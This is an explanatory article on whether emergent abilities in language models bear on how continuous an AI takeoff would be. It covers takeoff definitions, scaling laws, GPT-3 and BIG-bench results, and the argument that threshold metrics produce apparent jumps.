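# Emergent abilities in language models as evidence about takeoff continuity

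## Takeoff continuity, training loss and the meanings of emergence

An ability of large language models is called emergent if larger models have it, smaller models of the same kind don't, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The term became common after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. These results drew the attention of people who worry about advanced AI, because if arithmetic can appear suddenly as models grow, perhaps more dangerous skills can too, and perhaps the whole transition to superhuman AI will be abrupt. Sceptics suspect that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests, and that the models themselves improve steadily.

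### The takeoff dispute

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People disagree about whether progress through that period will be continuous, staying close to its earlier trend, or discontinuous, with a single step worth many years of that trend. If progress is continuous, weaker systems will already have changed the world before the most powerful ones exist, and people will have had some practice handling them. The world may look fairly ordinary shortly before a discontinuous jump.

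Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measurable definition of slow takeoff in 2018. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. So the test is roughly whether the economy spends a few years at growth rates like 19 per cent on its way to 100. Christiano expected that it would. He argued that a cruder version of any technology is easier to build than the finished one, and that a cruder version of very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

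Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the abrupt view, was happy to bet the other way under this definition. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate up to the end, because regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from visibly raising economic output. His objection shows a limit of the definition, which measures only the economy, where a large jump in what AI can do might have no visible effect for years.

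In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in any technology as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrive in one step, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By this measure, progress that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once is not a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it exceeds ten years, large if it exceeds a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

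AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) used this measure to examine 38 historical trends and found ten events that each produced a large, robust discontinuity. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but the rating of the best chess program never moved more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper bound than to a base rate.

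One of its cases shows that whether a jump exists can depend on the curve chosen to extend the past trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if one extends the trend as a straight line or an exponential, but none if one extends it as a hyperbola. Another case, land speed records, shows that progress can accelerate sharply and still be continuous. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, yet no record is more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through the whole series.

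Speed and continuity are therefore separate matters, although the words "slow" and "fast" make them easy to confuse. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. It gives about even odds that this takes less than three years. Such a takeoff would be very fast, but it could still follow a smooth curve.

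### Loss, scaling laws and task scores

The evidence about emergence starts with the pretraining loss, which hardly ever jumps. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the true next token. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better predictions. On text that the model has not seen before, the loss is also called log-perplexity.

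Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how perplexity is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model, given "I", assigns a probability of 0.05 to "really", then 0.2 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average, 2.30, is the sentence's log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means that the model did as well on average as if it had spread its probability evenly over ten tokens.

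Loss falls in a very regular way as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

Here C is the computation used in training, E is the loss that remains however much computation is used, because text is never fully predictable, and A and b are constants researchers estimate from earlier training runs. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above E, whatever the model's size. The formula predicts no sudden drops in loss. Wei and colleagues, who study exceptions to this pattern, acknowledge that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million.

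Most people, however, care about whether a model can do sums, fix code or answer questions about law, not about loss for its own sake. Researchers call tests of such abilities downstream tasks, and lower loss generally goes with better scores on them. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance that people notice, but he stresses that it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. In his account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training (the later stages, including reinforcement learning) lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. A system can therefore gain abilities without any change in its pretraining loss. For example, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics without further training.

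Task scores also change less smoothly than loss, perhaps partly because of how answers are scored. Exact match, a common scoring method, is a threshold metric, which gives no credit until the whole answer is right. For the sum 347 + 286, it gives full marks for 633 and none for 632. A smooth metric would instead record the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to 633. Suppose this probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1 over three generations of a model. The log-probability improves by 2.3 each time. But if some wrong answer is still more likely than 633, a model that always prints its most likely answer scores zero in all three generations. If 633 becomes the most likely answer in the fourth, the model may appear to have learned addition suddenly.

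According to the metric-artifact critique, many reported jumps are of this kind. But the all-or-nothing score may be closer than the smooth metric to what matters in practice because, as CSET observes, a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot perform it at all.

### What "emergent" means

Much of the confusion comes from the word "emergence". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace it to the English writer George Henry Lewes in 1877 and credit the physicist Philip Anderson with popularizing the idea. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could start from those laws and work out the rest. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that each level needs its own concepts.

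Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, whose nitrogen atom flips from one side of its three hydrogen atoms to the other about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate, and nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never flips, so it has a lasting left- or right-handedness that ammonia lacks. This new property is real, but it arises gradually, as flipping slows in larger molecules until it no longer matters. Anderson also wrote about phase transitions, such as those that produce crystals and superconductors, but these are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

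Taken this broadly, the term covers everything a neural network does, since engineers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends that conclusion and thinks the dispute over metrics misses the point. He argues that language models' abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in chemistry or biology, because they arise from many simple units interacting in a highly sensitive, nonlinear system. He cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion can alter a trained network as much as starting from entirely new random weights. This is good evidence that nobody can derive the finished network from its parts, but weak evidence of sudden change, because the loss of these same networks falls along curves that researchers can predict.

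Other researchers call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it. The standard example is few-shot learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) counts at least four meanings of the term in the literature and criticizes this one because it is hard to establish. Someone would have to show that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Developers of commercial models keep their data secret, and even for open models no method exists for tracing an output back to the text behind it. If the claim is only that the developers did not know what was in the data, then finding such an ability only shows them what the data contained, and training a model is a very expensive way to learn that. The criticism seems right.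 In any case, this usage describes where an ability comes from, which does not determine whether it appears gradually or suddenly.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. CSET notes that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor surprise, but the rest of their paper relies on both. It describes performance that stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it, a rise that extrapolation from small models would not have predicted. They call this a "phase transition", a term from physics, but allow that the critical scale is not a fixed property of the ability and that better training data may lower it. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, says the definition turned a loose metaphor into something rigorous.

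Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, disagree. They come from complexity science, where the mark of emergence is a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. A physicist describing water molecule by molecule has to follow the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict how water behaves without reference to its molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. To show it in a language model, researchers would have to find a small set of internal variables that explain the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights.

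Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold. Adding more parts may produce an organisation with a simpler description, or a rapid change such as a phase transition may produce one. The system may compress its internal representations and work with the compressed versions, or build an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. What it gains on one task may also help it solve different ones. Emergence is harder to establish in language models because they are "knowledge-in" systems, in the paper's terms. A quartz crystal, a "knowledge-out" system, gets its electrical properties from simple atoms following simple rules. A language model gets its behaviour from training that adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous body of human text, so its rich behaviour may be nothing more than successful engineering. Telling emergence from engineering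 requires examining the inside of the network, because test scores cannot distinguish them.

One of the better candidates that Krakauer and colleagues consider is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had given it, and scale played no part in the result. They are still cautious about calling this emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large bag of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network's predictions depend on it is weak. They also point out that a computer program that works only once its last control loop is in place will show a sudden leap in performance, although nothing has emerged. Berti and colleagues adopt this stricter standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They add that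 most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against that standard.

### From emergence to takeoff

Of these definitions of emergence, only Wei and colleagues' bears directly on takeoff. A discontinuity is a departure from an earlier trend, and only their definition concerns trends and failures to extrapolate them. Every ability of every language model could be emergent in Anderson's sense while progress remained perfectly gradual. The stricter standard matters indirectly, because a jump in a score would be much harder to attribute to the scoring method if it coincided with a reorganisation inside the network.

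The graphs in the emergence literature plot scores on particular tasks against model size or training compute, whereas AI Impacts measures progress in calendar years and Christiano's test is about world output. Anyone arguing from emergent abilities to a discontinuous takeoff therefore has to show that the jumps are real rather than a result of the scoring, and that sudden gains on single tasks are evidence about the path of AI as a whole. Even if every reported jump is real, takeoff could still be continuous, since many small jumps at different scales may add up to a smooth curve. Someone who rejects all the jumps can also still expect an abrupt takeoff, because, as Yudkowsky argues, smooth progress in a technology does not guarantee smooth effects on the world.

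## The first reports of sudden jumps between model sizes

The argument over emergence began with arithmetic tests. In 2020 OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested whether they could do arithmetic without being specifically trained for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes ten tests. Eight covered addition and subtraction with two to five digits, one covered two-digit multiplication, and one used small expressions such as 6 + (4 × 8). Each test had 2,000 random problems phrased as ordinary questions, and OpenAI scored the answers by exact match. In the few-shot version, the prompt began with fifty solved examples.

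The table gives the few-shot scores on addition and the training compute that Wei and colleagues list for each model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens each, so they differ in size but not in the amount of data.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.0% | 0.15% |
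| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smallest models span a fifty-fold range in size, but on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, the smallest got 3 right and the largest of the six got only 18. The next model got 168, and the last about 1,600. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) later described performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with a jump after that. This is fair for four- and five-digit sums, but the 13-billion-parameter model already got more than half of the two-digit sums right.

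OpenAI's researchers checked whether the largest model had memorized the answers. They searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. Its score on three-digit addition also rose with the number of solved examples in the prompt, from 34 per cent with none to 66 per cent with one and 80 per cent with fifty.

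Scores on other artificial tasks in the same paper rose much more steadily. In one, the model had to recover a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9 per cent. Here too, only the exact word counted as correct, so all-or-nothing scoring does not always produce a jump.

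Later in 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers fell smoothly with model size, but it also described what it called "phases of learning". The paper tested GPT-3 models on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones identified the topic as presidents but favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two.

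### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic generalised from such observations. They argued that developers can predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities, and they gave three examples. One was GPT-3's three-digit addition. Another was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 per cent. Every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60. The third was a set of Google models that write short programs. Their success rate rose from 6 to 13 per cent when model size roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

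Ganguli and colleagues argue that loss can change smoothly while abilities jump because any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model predicts. Similarly, daily weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The analogy shows that the two patterns are compatible, but it doesn't explain why a particular ability should jump, and they acknowledge that it is unclear when and why this happens.

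The examples are also weaker than they first look. In Wei and colleagues' data, the next Gopher model below 280 billion parameters has 7.1 billion, making it almost forty times smaller, and accuracy could have climbed steadily between those sizes. The program-writing models were much closer together in size, but the rise was only seven points.

### BIG-bench and its breakthrough score

Three examples cannot show how common jumps are. The Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench) offered a much larger sample. Researchers at Google asked the field for tasks that would test the limits of language models. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author took part, 450 people from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. The organizers ran them on models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters.

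In one task, the model had to name a film from a row of emojis. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that the simplest models answered one such question with a rambling sentence about a man, medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When researchers made the task multiple-choice, accuracy rose more gradually with model size.

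To find jumps systematically, the organizers gave each task two scores, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. Put the models in order of size and write down the change in performance from each one to the next. Then

linearity = R / (root mean square of the changes)

breakthroughness = R / (root median square of the changes)

R is the best performance minus the worst, and it is negative if the best came from the smaller of the two models. If performance rises by equal amounts across eight models, linearity and breakthroughness are both 7, because there are seven equal changes. If nearly all the improvement comes in one step, the median change is tiny, so breakthroughness is very large. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition have a linearity of about 2.9 and a breakthroughness of about 320.

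The second number is less impressive than it sounds. The median change in that series is a quarter of a percentage point, or five problems out of 2,000, so a little luck among the weakest models could halve or double the score. The formulas also ignore how far apart the models are in size. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters takes almost four doublings, so the 72-point rise in three-digit addition averages about 19 points per doubling. Two-digit addition is better evidence of a steep climb, even though its breakthroughness is only about 33, because it gained 44 points in a single doubling, from 6.7 to 13 billion. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used the scores to select tasks, but found them insufficient and had to inspect the curves by hand.

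Quanta Magazine reports that the organizers found breakthroughs on about 5 per cent of the tasks. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually. The jumps came mostly in tasks that had several steps or used what *Artificial Scientific Discovery* calls "brittle" metrics, so there was reason from the start to suspect the scoring.

### Wei and colleagues' catalogue

Wei and colleagues gathered results like these from five model families: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted performance on eight tasks against training compute, and the jumps came at different amounts of compute in different families. On a mixture of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's accuracy rose from near zero at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and LaMDA's at about 10^23, five times as much. The curves had similar shapes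 when plotted against parameter count, because most developers had increased compute roughly in step with model size.

The Word in Context test shows how badly people could misjudge what scale would do. In this test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its creators suspected that the architecture or training objective was the problem and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's basic design but beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times the compute.

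Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it helped large models but not small ones. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to think step by step. On school mathematics problems, it beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary by two of the co-authors, puts the crossover at 10^22. The largest model solved 57 per cent of the problems with this technique, according to Wei and Tay. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved one of 68 billion. Some techniques began to help at much smaller sizes. For example, letting a model write its working on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition from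 only 40 million parameters.

These techniques are weaker evidence of sudden change than the task scores are. Suppose accuracy rises smoothly both with and without a technique, but the curve with it starts lower and climbs faster. The two curves will cross somewhere, and the technique will count as emergent even though neither curve jumps.

Wei later published *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list that people often cite as a measure of how widespread emergence is. It contains 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven individual tasks from other papers and twelve prompting or training techniques. The total is easy to misread because almost a third of it comes from one comparison between two models on one exam. Forty-four of the MMLU subjects, from marketing to virology, emerged between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla.

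The BIG-bench entries come from a more complete survey, in which Wei and colleagues classified 210 tasks by looking at the curves. They labelled 67 tasks (32 per cent) emergent and 58 (28 per cent) smoothly improving. On another 45 (21 per cent), no model beat chance. The other 40 (19 per cent) fitted none of these categories, for example because performance fell with size or the test had too few questions. By this count, emergence was slightly more common than smooth improvement, although Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* says that most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly.

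PaLM explains part of the gap between 32 per cent and the organizers' 5 per cent, since 42 of the 67 tasks emerged only with that family. Without those 42 tasks, the share is 12 per cent. Judgement probably explains much of the rest. Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" is subjective, which is why two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. Even so, they list a task on the periodic table as smoothly improving and elsewhere in the paper present it as an example of emergence. It seems safest to say that between a twentieth and a third of the tasks jumped, depending on the models and on who was judging.

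### Weaknesses of comparing model sizes

Each jump on these graphs is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one, which was often much larger. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On the 25 tasks that emerged at 540 billion, the two smaller PaLM models scored low and the largest scored high, and nobody knows what a 200-billion-parameter model would have scored.

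Model size was rarely the only thing that changed. The larger of the two Chinchilla models behind the 44 MMLU entries had ten times as many parameters as the smaller one, nearly seven times as much training data and about 66 times as much total compute. The GPT-3 and PaLM families each used a fixed amount of training data, but models from different families also differed in their data, architecture and way of splitting text into tokens.

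Some tests were too small to locate a jump reliably. The logical-arguments task, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has 32 questions, so chance alone will typically shift a score near 50 per cent by about nine points. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) dropped another of Wei and colleagues' examples, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and its results too variable. GPT-3's arithmetic tests don't have this weakness, because each has 2,000 problems.

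Noise is more misleading when researchers select tasks because they show jumps. With about 200 tasks and only a few models tested on each, some curves will look flat and then steep by chance, and these will be overrepresented in a collection of striking curves. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) explicitly selected some of its tasks this way, choosing ones on which PaLM's performance was flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and suddenly improved at 540 billion. This is a sensible way to find hard tasks, but the resulting suite cannot show how often abilities emerge.

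Chance doesn't explain all the jumps, because some recur. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, after removing tasks with fewer than 100 examples. The network's predictions of held-back results explained 94 per cent of the variation on emergent tasks and 95 per cent on the others, and one of the arithmetic tasks that jumped was among the easiest to predict. The researchers suspect that the network had learned the jump from similar models or prompts. If so, the jump was a repeatable pattern, but predicting missing results from known ones is much easier than forecasting a jump that no model has yet made.

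Each point in these graphs also normally represents a single training run. Berti and colleagues describe later experiments in which researchers trained hundreds of small networks at each size and found that, near a breakthrough, some runs succeeded and others failed. They also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This analysis is a useful check on conclusions drawn from a few famous models, but pooling so many different models could hide real jumps. If each family improves abruptly at a different size, the average across families will still rise gradually.

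### The same abilities in smaller models

Wei and colleagues recognized that parameter count alone does not determine when an ability emerges. On fourteen BIG-bench tasks, including identifying films from emoji, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion beat chance. That PaLM model also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggest that better data, including more code and more languages, and design differences, such as splitting numbers into single digits, may explain the result. They also list three tasks that emerged with the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, but these cannot be jumps between PaLM sizes because that model is the smallest in its family.

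Researchers also got techniques to work in smaller models than before. Instruction tuning had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

Smaller models later did well at arithmetic too. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, that did well on the four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 mostly got wrong. Its developers had trained it specifically for arithmetic and taught it to break numbers into digits, so the comparison is not quite fair. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested general-purpose models without that training, and those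 with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5 and 100 per cent of simple additions right. Developers now train models of that size on far more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, so these results rule out a fixed threshold in parameters but not one that depends on both parameters and data.

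## How a threshold metric turns smooth progress into a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained some of the jumps they reported. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. On six of their BIG-bench tasks, they also found that the loss on the correct answers fell even across small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which involve no long answer, and the falling loss did not let them predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

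In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned the suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it. The paper is the best-known statement of the metric-artifact critique and won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It attributes the reported jumps to three causes: metrics that distort a model's error rate per token, tests too small to register the rare successes of small models, and too few large models, which leaves wide gaps between model sizes.

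### From smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose that the models in a family differ only in their number of parameters, N, and that their loss on each token of an answer follows a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, that probability is

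p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. Exact match requires all L, so

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues use a smooth metric called token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the average distance is about L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

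| Probability of each token (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

If a model's per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its average number of mistakes on a 20-token answer falls evenly from ten to six to two. But its exact-match score rises from about one in a million to less than one in a thousand, and then to 12 per cent. Raising p by another nine points, to 0.99, takes the score to 82 per cent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a chain of r reasoning steps. If each step succeeds with probability q, the whole chain succeeds with probability q^r.

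Longer answers produce sharper jumps when the score is plotted against p, but not when it is plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, as in the emergence graphs. There, under the power law, longer answers move the jump to larger models without making it steeper, and the steepness depends on how fast the loss falls. Suppose the loss per token is 1 for a model with a billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Over four such sizes, exact match on a five-token answer is 0.7, 8, 29 and 54 per cent. On a 20-token answer it is practically zero, then 0.005, 0.7 and 8 per cent, which is the same climb two steps later.

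The weakest point of the derivation is its first line, which assumes that loss on the answers to one particular task falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text, and an average can fall smoothly even when its parts do not. Some direct evidence supports the assumption for individual tasks, including the six BIG-bench tasks and OpenAI's 2020 finding that loss on correct arithmetic answers fell smoothly with model size. The formula also leaves out E, the loss that no amount of computation removes. This is reasonable for an addition problem, which has only one right answer, but not for ordinary prose.

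GPT-3's scores allow a rough check. If accuracy is p^L and the loss follows a power law, the negative logarithm of accuracy should also follow one, shrinking by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size. On two-digit addition, it shrank by about 12 per cent as the model grew from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters, which is more than a doubling. It then shrank by 72 per cent from 6.7 to 13 billion, which is slightly less than a doubling. The test had 2,000 problems, too many for chance to explain the difference. So a single power law for the loss, combined with accuracy of p^L, does not reproduce this jump.

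A different threshold might still produce a jump. The formula describes a model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always outputs its most likely token has a second threshold. In the example of 347 + 286, the right answer never appears until it becomes more likely than the most likely wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues respond to the point about tasks without long answers by noting that multiple-choice tests also have such a threshold. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade gives a model full marks if it puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, and zero otherwise. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 scores 0, 0 and 1. With two options, the Brier score, a smooth alternative, is the squared difference between that probability and 1, so it improves from 0.30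 to 0.26 to 0.24.

A threshold metric explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If different questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average score will rise gradually even though each question switches abruptly from fail to pass. For the test score to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

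### Where the independence assumption fails

Raising p to the power L treats the tokens as independent and equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues say the independence assumption is untrue and call a constant error rate "empirically false", but they keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

Independence is less important than it seems. For any model that writes one token at a time, the probability of an exact answer is

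p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

where each factor is the probability of the right token given the question and all the right tokens before it. This is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the tokens depend heavily on one another. It is also the kind of probability that the loss measures. The formula goes wrong if someone puts in the accuracy of each digit taken separately.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) asked models to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13, which rose to 0.43 when it was given all the correct earlier digits.

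Even the exact product of the token probabilities can understate a model's chance of success, because it covers only one sequence of tokens. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a question may have several acceptable answers, and that a model can often write the same answer with different tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can produce "123" in at least three ways.

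Unequal difficulty across digits matters more for the critique. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found that two small models multiplying three- to five-digit numbers were most accurate on the first and last digits of the answer and least accurate in the middle. If an answer has four easy digits at 0.99 accuracy and one hard digit at 0.5, the exact-match score is 48 per cent, almost entirely because of the hard digit. As accuracy on that digit improves, the score rises nearly in proportion, so the threshold metric hardly bends the curve. A sudden jump in the score would then mean a sudden jump in accuracy on the hard digit, and the critique denies that such jumps happen.

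Some arithmetic errors seem to be independent and others shared. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Many errors came at close carries, columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where the model wrongly carried a one or failed to carry it. These errors looked largely independent. If a model fails independently at each close carry with probability p, its chance of correctly adding two numbers with n close carries should be (1 − p)^n. On problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, the independence assumption usually gave a close match to the observed pattern of first errors, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

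So the power rule can work, but with a smaller exponent. Only about one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of 20-digit numbers has about four places where the model is likely to make a mistake. If it gets each of those right 90 per cent of the time, its accuracy is 66 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if all 20 tokens were equally risky.

In the other common error in the same experiment, the model misaligned the two numbers, as if it were adding 123456 to 5555550 instead of 555555. This one mistake made nearly the whole answer wrong, so the errors in individual digits were not independent of each other. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were of this kind. GPT-5 also did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three. It was sometimes more accurate on a longer sum than on a shorter one, whereas under the simple power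 rule a longer sum is always harder.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the independent-token formula because it fits their data badly. They suppose instead that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over a task and cause a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. This gives

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

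where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate per token, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. They tested the formula on eight tasks, including multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they made the model follow a fixed procedure, so the model may have been using different methods for different lengths.

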